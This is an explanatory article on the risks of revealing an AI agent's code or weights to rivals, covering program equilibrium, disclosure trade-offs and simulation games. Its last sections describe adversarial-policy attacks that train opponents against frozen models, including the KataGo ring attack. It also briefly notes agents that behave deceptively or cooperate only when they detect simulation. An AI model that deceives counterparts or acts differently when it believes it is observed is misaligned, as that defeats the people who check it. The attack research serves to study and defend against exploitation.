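# Revealing an AI agent's code or weights to a rival: the risks and the ways to limit them

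## What one agent learns by reading another's code

An AI agent is a software system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out with little supervision, usually on behalf of an owner. Agents may bid in advertising auctions or negotiate delivery contracts, and the other party is increasingly an agent too. Each side then has reason to predict how the other will behave. People and firms rely on references, contracts and reputations for this. Because an agent is software, its owner can offer more direct evidence by giving the other side its code to read.

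The same disclosure can hurt the agent that makes it, here called the revealer. The agent that receives it, here called the rival, may have opposed interests. The revealer's exposure is the loss it can suffer from what the rival learns about it. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied the extreme case, in which each side reads the other's entire program before acting. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this field open-source game theory. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions as programs.

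### Policies and access

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In an ordinary program, people write that rule as code, and a reader can follow it line by line, such as "if the offer is below 100, refuse". In a neural network, the rule is encoded in the weights, the learned numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and a reader has to run or analyse the network to find out whether it refuses offers below 100.

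A rival can have three kinds of access to an agent's policy. With white-box access, it can read the code or weights, like a competitor with a copy of the file. With grey-box access, it can run the model on any input but can't read it, like a competitor with an unlimited test account. With black-box access, it sees only the agent's ordinary behaviour, like a customer haggling with a shop's pricing agent.

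Other fields define these kinds of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts freely chosen queries as black-box and keeps "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, such as the activity of inner neurons. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the grey-box investigator has logs and prompts but no weights. Between rivals, it matters a great deal whether one side can try out situations that have not yet arisen, so it helps to separate watching from testing. Code and weights can also be revealed separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts weights under white-box access but puts source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

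### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example for the value of reading code is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives an everyday version in which two programmers each decide whether to open their spare disk space for common use. Both gain if both open it, but each would most like to use the other's disk and keep their own closed. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's first in each pair.

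| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose neither player can see the other's program. If the other cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, defecting gets a player 1 more than cooperating would and leaves the other with 2 less. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

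Both players already know the payoffs, so better information about them would not help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that it would help if one player made a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player would then get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so would cooperate. Readable code is one way to make such a commitment.

### Programs that read each other

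In the open-source version of the game, each owner submits a program, and each program receives the other's code as input before choosing. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, character for character, and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

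When both owners submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each owner gets 2. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program defects and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs that read each other's code. It supports cooperation that the original game does not.

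The kind of access strongly affects what an observer can learn about this program. A black-box observer sees a single move. A grey-box tester could run the program against thousands of opponents, see it defect every time, and conclude that it always defects, unless one opponent happened to be an exact copy. A white-box reader learns the condition from one line of the code.

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result. Any outcome the players can reach can occur in a program equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to punish it. The outcome can be unequal. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above,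 the first averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first still accepts, because mutual defection would give it only 1. Mutual transparency therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine how the players divide the gains.

The copy-matching program helps two owners only if they have agreed on the exact text in advance. Critch notes that a single added comment in the other program's text makes it defect, and that C++ and Python versions would defect against each other.

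In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) had programs try to prove how an opponent will behave instead of comparing texts. Their program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell call their version DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DUPOC reads the opponent's code, then checks each string of characters up to a fixed length, looking for a valid proof that the opponent, given DUPOC's own code, cooperates. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

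No opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while it cooperates, the outcome that gives DUPOC 0 and the rival 3. Suppose a rival studies DUPOC's code and writes a program that defects against it. The statement "the rival's program cooperates" is then false, so a sound proof system, which proves only true statements, contains no proof of it. DUPOC's search for a proof therefore fails, and DUPOC defects too.

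Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough. This isn't obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted defection.

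The argument takes a few lines. Let A be the statement that the first copy cooperates with the second, let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and let □ in front of a statement mean that a proof of it exists. From the code alone, the proof system can establish that

□B → A and □A → B.

A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so it follows that

□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

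If two copies of DUPOC can be proved to cooperate with each other, they do. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, the system can prove the statement. A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, and both copies find it. This argument ignores limits on the length of proofs, but Critch supplied a version of the theorem for programs with a finite search. Two copies of DUPOC are also a program equilibrium. Each owner gets 2, and neither can get 3 by switching to another program, because no program can exploit DUPOC.

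The proof concerns what the opponent does, so spacing, comments and programming language no longer matter. The guarantee still assumes that the proof system is sound and that the code on display is the code that runs. Critch and colleagues stipulate that each agent carries a valid copy of its own source, but in practice somebody has to check that the copy matches the running code.

### Prediction, exploitation and manipulation

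A rival that has read an agent's code can do three kinds of harm with it.

*Prediction* means that the rival knows the revealer's next move and chooses its own accordingly. A goalkeeper who knows which corner the kicker has chosen will save more penalties, even if the kicks have no flaw. Oesterheld says trading bots are kept secret for the same reason, because trading is roughly zero-sum and a competitor who could foresee a firm's orders would profit at its expense.

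*Exploitation* means that the rival finds a situation in which the policy does something its owner would not want, and then brings that situation about. Reading the code can help the rival find such a situation. Oesterheld recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, held around 2014, for programs that could read each other's code. Many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained those words and defected anyway.

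*Manipulation* means that the rival chooses its own commitments or messages so that the revealer's policy responds in the rival's favour. For example, if a tenant knows that a landlord will take any offer rather than let a flat stand empty into the next month, the tenant can wait until the last day and make one low, final offer. The landlord's rule works as intended, but the tenant has chosen the offer it responds to. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) predicts that deployed agents will compete to be the player who commits first and leaves the other to adapt, which economists call the Stackelberg leader. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists extortion and brinkmanship among the dangers of agents that can make credible commitments.

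DUPOC suffers none of these harms in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Being predictable helps it, because a rival that knows DUPOC will return provable cooperation has a reason to cooperate provably. Because the proof system is sound, a rival can't exploit DUPOC, and one that commits to defection gets defection back. DUPOC loses nothing by disclosure in this game, since its worst payoff is 1, the same as it would get if neither agent could read the other's code. The danger must come from things the example leaves out, including private information, imperfect policies and games in which being predictable hurts.

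In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players know all the payoffs, so a program's code reveals only how it will choose. A purchasing agent's code may also contain the highest price its owner will pay. A seller who reads that the limit is 500 can ask for 499, however carefully the owner wrote the rest of the policy. The basic theorems do not cover this case. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* does, and claims to be the first study of program equilibrium under private information.

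Most real policies also fall short of DUPOC. For example, a program that cooperates with everyone gets 2 against FairBot, which cooperates with any program it can prove will cooperate with it. But the same program gets 0 against PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues also built, because PrudentBot requires additional proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector.

A more surprising case is the reverse of DUPOC, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, which sounds friendlier. When the limit on proof length is too small for any proof, two copies cooperate and get 2 each. When the limit is large, both copies find a proof, through Löb's theorem, that they will both defect, so they defect and get 1 each. Since the rule is the same in both cases, the loss comes entirely from their greater capacity to read each other's code. Critch and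 colleagues conclude that institutions whose inner workings are about to become visible should consider moving to a DUPOC kind of rule first.

The theorem fits neural networks even less well. Oesterheld likes the proof-based work but questions how many practical programs anyone can prove things about, and he and Filan treat it partly as a metaphor for agents that hold well-founded beliefs about each other. Beliefs are weaker than proofs, and Duclaux and colleagues show that a version of DUPOC that receives only partial information about its opponent can lose its protection against exploitation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

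Finally, in some games any predictability hurts a player. Suppose a penalty kicker scores 1 when the ball and goalkeeper go to different sides and −1 when they go to the same side, with the goalkeeper's payoffs reversed. If the kicker chooses each side with probability one half, the average result is 0 whatever the goalkeeper does, so reading the rule "toss a fair coin" doesn't help the goalkeeper. A goalkeeper who can also read the result of the toss, or the stored number from which a computer generates it, saves every shot, and the kicker's average falls to −1. A kicker whose code shoots left 60% of the time loses on average even if each toss stays secret, because the goalkeeper can always dive left, which gives the kicker an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A proof-based program does not help here, because the players have no joint gain from cooperating.

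## Working out whether disclosure pays

DUPOC could safely show its code because it had nothing to hide in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most agents contain something a rival could use, so an owner has to weigh what the agent stands to gain against what it stands to lose, both relative to disclosing nothing. The gain comes from any better agreement that becomes possible once the rival can check how the agent will behave. The loss comes from whatever else the rival learns. Disclosure is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the loss.

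### An army with a weak point

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, gives an example that contains both amounts. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1, the rival, offers country 2, the revealer, a share of it. If country 2 refuses, they fight, the winner takes the whole territory and both sides suffer damage from the fighting. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

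DiGiovanni and Clifton give their example in symbols, but it is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1.

| Country 2's army | Country 2 expects from war | Country 1 expects from war |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| **Weak** | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |

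Country 1 has two sensible offers. Either kind of army accepts 0.5, which leaves country 1 with 0.5. Only a weak army accepts 0.1. That offer leaves country 1 with 0.9 if the army is weak, but it leads to war, worth 0.3 to country 1, if the army is strong. If country 1 thinks the army is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth

0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.9 − 0.6q,

which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below two-thirds. So a country 1 that thinks a strong army less than two-thirds likely offers 0.1, and war follows if the army is in fact strong. That war costs the two sides 0.2 between them.

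A strong country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army. If the two sides then split the saved 0.2 equally, country 2 gets 0.6 and country 1 gets 0.4, so each is 0.1 better off than at war.

But the inspectors also see a weak point, which is in one of two places. Before the inspection, country 1 thinks the two places are equally likely, and it doesn't make a sneak attack on either because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After the inspection, it attacks the right place, whether or not the countries are at war. Country 2 therefore discloses only if it would lose less from the attack than the 0.1 it gains from the agreement. If it loses 0.05, it ends up with 0.55, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by fighting. If it loses 0.15, it ends up with 0.45, so it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

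Refusing to disclose can leave the two countries worse off in total, even after allowing for the attack. Suppose the attack lowers country 2's payoff by 0.15 and raises country 1's by 0.05. Each country then gets 0.45 after disclosure, for a total of 0.9, compared with 0.8 in a war. Country 2 still refuses, because it loses 0.15 from the attack and gets only half of the 0.2 gained by avoiding war.

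The revealer's share of the saving therefore matters as much as the size of the weak point. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, country 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Once it knows country 2's army is strong, it offers 0.5, the least that country 2 will accept. Country 2 would have got 0.5 from war anyway, so it gains nothing by disclosing, and even a tiny weak point is a reason to refuse. An owner who expects the other side to dictate terms after reading the code should expect to gain about nothing from disclosure.

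The same arithmetic covers weak points that a rival may not find. An attack that would reduce country 2's payoff by 0.15 but has only a 50% chance of happening reduces it by 0.075 on average, so country 2 would disclose. Future dealings weaken the case for disclosure. A weakness that loses the revealer only 0.04 in each negotiation loses it 0.2 over five, and an owner can't take back a file once the rival has copied it.

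DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face this problem if revealing one fact means sharing their source code or all the parameters of a neural network without cleanly separated modules. The loss in the example arises because country 2 cannot show its army without also showing its weak point. It would show its army if it could keep the weak point hidden, or if country 1 had first bound itself not to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton go on to build conditional arrangements of this second kind.

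### Why silence doesn't always reveal the secret

According to a classic argument, refusing to disclose can't work for long. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, trace it to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. Suppose there is no weak point, and a country's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. If every country keeps quiet, the rival assumes the average, 0.4. A country at 0.6 can get better terms by proving its strength, so it does. The rival then knows that a silent country is at 0.2 or 0.4 and assumes 0.3, so a country at 0.4 gains by proving its strength too. Only the weakest countries stay silent, so the rival can identify them. Economists call this process unraveling.

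The argument assumes that a revealer can withhold evidence but can't fake it, that the rival knows evidence was available, and that somebody in every silent group strictly gains by disclosing. The last assumption fails when disclosure exposes a weak point. Suppose an attack on it lowers the revealer's payoff by 0.15. A strong country stays silent because disclosure would leave it with 0.45 instead of 0.5. A weak country also stays silent, because it gets 0.1 by accepting the low offer and would get only 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 by disclosing, even with an equal split of the saving. Country 1 therefore learns nothing from silence. If it began by thinking the two kinds equally likely, it still does, so it offers 0.1, and war breaks out half the time.

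Country 1 also cannot force disclosure by assuming the worst about a silent country, because no single assumption is the worst. A country with its weak point in the north wants country 1 to believe the weak point is in the south, and a country with its weak point in the south wants the reverse. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a theorem by Hagenbach and colleagues that guarantees full unraveling if no types form such a cycle, with each wanting to pass for the next.

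Unraveling can fail even without a weak point if the rival sets the terms. Suppose the purchasing agent's code contains its limit, the most its owner will pay, and a seller with no costs thinks this limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. The seller's best price is then 500. An agent with a limit of 800 buys at that price and keeps 300 for its owner, but if it proves its limit, the seller asks 800 and the agent keeps nothing. An agent with a limit of 400 gets no deal if it stays silent, and if it proves its exact limit, the seller asks 400 and it still keeps nothing. If it could prove only that its limit is below 500, the seller's best price would fall to 250 and the agent would keep 150.

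Ali and colleagues show that theory predicts little in such cases. Under assumptions that cover monopoly pricing, insurance and some policy negotiations, they prove that voluntary disclosure can lead to almost any outcome that the informed side could reach by committing in advance to a rule for releasing information, including full disclosure, partial disclosure and none. The result also applies to the two countries. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that without the weak point a strong country 2 would prefer to prove its strength. But if country 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, country 2 gets 0.5 whether or not it proves its strength, so it has no reason to refuse an inspection or to ask for one.

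Ali and colleagues list other known obstacles to unraveling, including costs of disclosure, rivals who fail to draw the inference, and doubt about whether the informed side has any evidence to show. The last probably applies to many AI agents. An agent that declines to show its code may have something to hide, or its owner may have no safe way to prove anything about it.

### When surprise is worth more than a settlement

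A revealer can also lose because the disclosed fact helps the rival in the dispute itself, rather than in a separate attack as in the weak-point example. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) models an attacker that can prove its strength for free and with complete credibility, but sometimes prefers to hide it and fight.

In the model, the attacker can use an expected route or a second route, and only the attacker knows how likely the second is to succeed. The defender guards one of them, which lowers the attacker's chance there. Suppose, for example, that guarding a route halves the attacker's chance, that the expected route wins with probability 0.4 if unguarded, and that war costs each side 0.06. The second route, if unguarded, wins with probability 0.8 for a strong attacker, 0.4 for a middling one and 0.2 for a weak one. If the attacker proves its type, the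 two sides settle and share the saved costs equally. If it hides its type, the defender has to guess. The last column assumes that the defender guards the expected route 70% of the time.

| Attacker | Gets by proving its type and settling | Expects from hiding its type and fighting |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| **Middling** | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| **Weak** | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The strong attacker fights because surprise is worth more to it than half the saved costs. The weak attacker does equally well either way, since the defender wastes effort guarding a route the attacker would never use. Only the middling attacker clearly gains by disclosure. This matches one of Lindsey's equilibria, in which strong attackers always fight, middling ones always disclose, and weak ones sometimes fight and sometimes disclose. That equilibrium occurs when war is moderately costly and the defender thinks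 a strong attacker unlikely. If war costs enough, all three types disclose.

Lindsey also gives a case in which disclosure worked. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, Confederate forces demanded the surrender of Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their artillery, and he surrendered. Their army of about 24,000 was so much larger than his garrison that he could have done little with the information. By contrast, the Allies had reason to keep their mobile harbours secret before the Normandy landings in 1944. The harbours let them land without first capturing a port, and the Germans could have moved their defences if they had known about them.

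### The price at which an agent gives in

Nobody has a reason to threaten an agent that always refuses to give in. Most owners would still want their agent to pay a small sum to prevent a disaster, which should rarely be necessary because large threats usually take a lot of resources to make. Such an agent has a capitulation threshold, the size of threatened harm at which it gives in. Its owner would like everyone to believe that the threshold is infinite, but anyone who reads the code can see that it is finite.

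Suppose some agents pay 100 when threatened with harm of at least 1,000, while others pay only when the harm reaches 10,000. Making a threat credible costs a rival 6% of the threatened harm. If the rival thinks the two kinds of agent are equally common, a threat of 1,000 costs 60 and brings in 50 on average, so it threatens no one. If it reads in an agent's code that the threshold is 1,000, it can spend 60 to collect 100. Disclosure then costs that agent 100 each time the rival threatens it. An agent with the higher threshold loses nothing by disclosure, because the rival would have to spend 600 to collect 100.

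Secrecy protects agents with a low threshold for giving in to threats only while enough of the others stay silent too. If the rival thinks that 70% of agents have the low threshold, a threat of 1,000 brings in 70 on average, so the rival threatens everybody. Agents with the high threshold refuse but risk suffering the harm, so they now gain by proving that threats won't work on them. Their proofs expose the agents that can't offer one. An owner deciding whether to publish a threshold therefore needs to know what rivals already assume about silent agents. A rival can also sometimes find a threshold without reading any code, by raising its threats step by step.

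### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or hold course. Each wants the other to yield, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. The payoffs might look like this, with the row player's first.

| | Other yields | Other holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Hold** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can see the other's plan, there is an equilibrium in which each holds half the time and gets 1.5 on average. Suppose one owner instead discloses a program that predicts the other driver's move and chooses the best reply. It never crashes and never yields unnecessarily. A rival who has read it submits a program that always holds. The disclosed program predicts this and yields, so the rival gets 3 and the owner who disclosed gets 1. The landlord who takes any last-day offer loses in the same way.

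A firmer program is safer to disclose, but firmness is riskier in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A DUPOC for Chicken would hold unless it could prove that the other driver will yield. Two copies would both yield and get 2 each, and a rival that reads the code before choosing its own program does best by provably yielding. But if the rival has already fixed a program that always holds, both get 0. DUPOC could get 1 by yielding to that rival, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma its best reply to a defector is to defect. An owner who discloses such a program is betting that the rival has not yet committed.

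### When one player can simulate the other

These examples don't show how often readability helps or harms. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate the other in exchange for a fixed deduction from its payoff. The simulator runs the other's code, sees exactly what it will do, and chooses the best reply.

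Their main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI assistant invest it. If the assistant cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it defects, it takes all the money. Without simulation, Alice expects it to defect and doesn't invest, so neither gains anything. Suppose the company then shares enough of the code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant. In the new equilibrium, the assistant defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and trusts it without simulating the rest of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

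Some defection remains because if the assistant never defected, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and the assistant would then gain by defecting. Cheaper simulation reduces defection without making her simulate more often. If simulation cost $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, but the assistant would defect only 1% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a class of games they call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the player open to simulation could visibly commit to one action. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and barring certain ties between payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do better than in any equilibrium without simulation. Disclosure therefore helps both sides when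 the rival's lack of trust is the only obstacle to a better outcome.

Outside that class the results vary:

- In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. If one player wins by guessing another's secret number, for example, the second player should keep its code hidden.
- In a "commitment game", simulation can help the player whose code is open and hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and voluntary. The simulated player would normally choose one action whatever happens, and the simulator gets 2 and the simulated player 1. If the simulated player can be sure that the other will read its code, it can commit to the action it would otherwise avoid. The simulator's best reply then gives the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2.
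- In Chicken, if someone pays one driver to simulate the other, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the simulated driver holds and the simulator yields. The player with the open code wins, provided that its code says "hold".
- In a joint project, simulation can hurt both players. Two partners could make 100 each from a startup, and one of them then locks the profits behind a four-letter password. The other won't guess, because a wrong guess means prison. If it can cheaply simulate its partner's choice of password, it will steal the money. The partner foresees this and never joins the project.

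In the password case, as in the weak-point example, the rival learns a secret along with the evidence it needs for trust. An agent's code may contain actual passwords or keys, which its owner should remove before showing the code to anyone.

There is no simple general test for which kind of game an owner faces. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players is co-NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all games. If simulation requires few resources and the payoffs contain no coincidental ties, however, a computer can find every equilibrium quickly. An owner who can write down the possible actions and payoffs can therefore often work out the answer. The model assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real interaction. An agent that can recognise a simulation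 can cooperate in it and then defect in the real interaction.

### Simulation when the agent can toss a coin

The 2023 results also assume that the simulator can predict the outcome of any random choice the agent makes. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the simulator learns how likely the agent is to take each action, but not which one it will take.

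This undoes the benefit in the simplest trust game. Bob's robot asks Alice for $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each side makes $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. Simulation costs $2,000. Bob would earn more from a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than from one that always cooperates, and Alice, having simulated it, would still expect to profit by trusting it. He can keep lowering the rate to 85%, where her expected profit just covers the cost of the simulation. But once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that leaves her expected profit above zero, so Bob can go lower still, to 83.5%, where she expects to make $200. Alice foresees that simulation won't repay its cost, so she doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk away.

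Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, this kind of simulation can't add an equilibrium that is better for both players. An agent that delivers after being paid is in that position, so its owner may show the code and find that the buyer still has no reason to pay for a careful reading.

Simulation can help again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, for example by routing the deal through a safer but more heavily taxed jurisdiction. Under partial trust, each side makes $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses only $25,000 if it defects. If Bob lowers the cooperation rate below about 88%, she switches from full to partial trust, and he loses more from the switch than he gains from the extra cheating. He therefore keeps the rate at about 88%, and both sides profit if the simulation cost is low enough. Kovařík and colleagues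 prove a general version of this result for games with graded levels of trust, provided that full trust is valuable enough to the simulated player. They also find that simulation can help when the players must coordinate as well as trust each other.

Unpredictable randomness can also protect the revealer. Kovařík and colleagues show that when cooperation depends on the simulated agent's privacy, both sides can do better if the simulator learns only probabilities. In the startup example, the partner's program could draw its password when it runs, using a random source that the other side can't predict. Someone reading the code would learn only that all 456,976 four-letter passwords are equally likely, so they would have no more reason to guess than before.

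## How a rival exploits a policy it can study

In the examples so far, a rival could work out its best move from a short rule or a table of payoffs. Most advanced agents are neural networks, and nobody can work out the best move against a large network just by thinking about it. But a rival with a copy can practise against it as often as it likes until it finds a way to win. An owner can do the same before disclosing anything, to estimate how much harm disclosure might do.

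### Best responses and exploitability

A best response to a policy is the policy that earns the most against it. A policy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent earns against it than against optimal play. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 against every opponent, so this policy's exploitability is 0.

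Suppose an agent's code makes it play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A rival who knows this mix can compare how well rock, paper and scissors would each do against it.

| Rival always plays | Wins | Loses | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| **Paper** | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
| **Scissors** | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Against a rock-paper-scissors agent that plays rock too often, the best response is always to play paper, and the agent's exploitability is 0.1 a game. A rival who has read the code can play paper from the first game, while one who could only watch would need about 200 games to distinguish the extra rocks clearly from chance.

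The rival gains much more if it also reads the random seed, the stored number that determines the program's random choices. It can then predict every choice, so it wins every time and gains 1 a game instead of 0.1. The seed reveals nothing more about how the agent tends to play, so an owner has no reason to disclose it.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so nobody can calculate a best response as they can in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers instead approximate one with reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. They freeze the agent under attack, usually called the victim, and have a new network play against it many times. The new network starts with more or less random moves. It receives a reward for winning, and training makes the choices that led to wins more likely. Because the victim never changes,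 the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, which is much easier than learning against an opponent that adapts. The attacker never needs to understand why the victim makes mistakes.

The network this process produces is an adversarial policy. Its winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a longer or better search might find a stronger attack.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Adversarial Policies* on simulated robots that compete in simple sports. Other researchers had trained the victim policies by playing them against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. In one game, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it. An ordinary blocker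 won 47% of the time, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The adversary won by influencing what the runner saw. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position, the runner won 99% of the time against the adversary but did worse than before against ordinary blockers. Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

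The attack did not always work. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, where falling over loses the match, adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims. They did even worse in sumo between four-legged robots, where the victim observes fewer numbers about its opponent that an adversary could manipulate.

More training can also make a policy harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker by training opponents against frozen versions of it. The opponents won about 1 unit a round against an early version but about 0.25 against later ones.

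An owner can estimate its exposure in the same way before disclosing anything. The owner freezes a copy of its agent, trains an opponent against the copy with as much computing power as a real rival might use, and measures how far the agent's average payoff falls. Multiplying that fall by the expected number of dealings gives a minimum estimate of the loss from a rival that does the same.

None of this requires reading the weights, and whether reading them would make attacks easier is a separate question. Gleave and colleagues call their attacker's access black-box, but the attacker could play as many practice matches as it liked, which is closer to grey-box access as defined earlier. An obfuscated copy that still runs would work just as well for practice.

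### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were far from expert athletes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a much stronger agent would be harder to exploit, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

The attacker had grey-box access, so it could give KataGo's network any board position and see which moves the network favoured. Go programs choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and they normally assume that the opponent plays the same way they do. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and planned around them.

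The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

Repeating the training against the patched version of KataGo exposed a deeper flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. In the current version of the paper, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. An earlier version reported just over 77%. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions, which takes more than an hour a move on expensive home hardware, the adversary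 won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Wang and colleagues found that their adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary therefore wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by being a stronger Go player overall.

KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. An owner therefore can't rely on an agent's confidence to detect that a rival is exploiting it.

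Other Go programs shared the weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs that it had not been trained against. These rates are low, but the adversary was still choosing its moves by predicting how KataGo would play. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Other players have since used the trick to beat several more programs.

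An agent that shares its training method with a public system can therefore be partly exposed before its owner discloses anything. A rival can practise on the public system and use what it learns against the agent. Disclosing one agent may likewise expose others that the owner built in a similar way.

### Repairing the Go programs

KataGo's developers began training it on the ring attack in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired program, and it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

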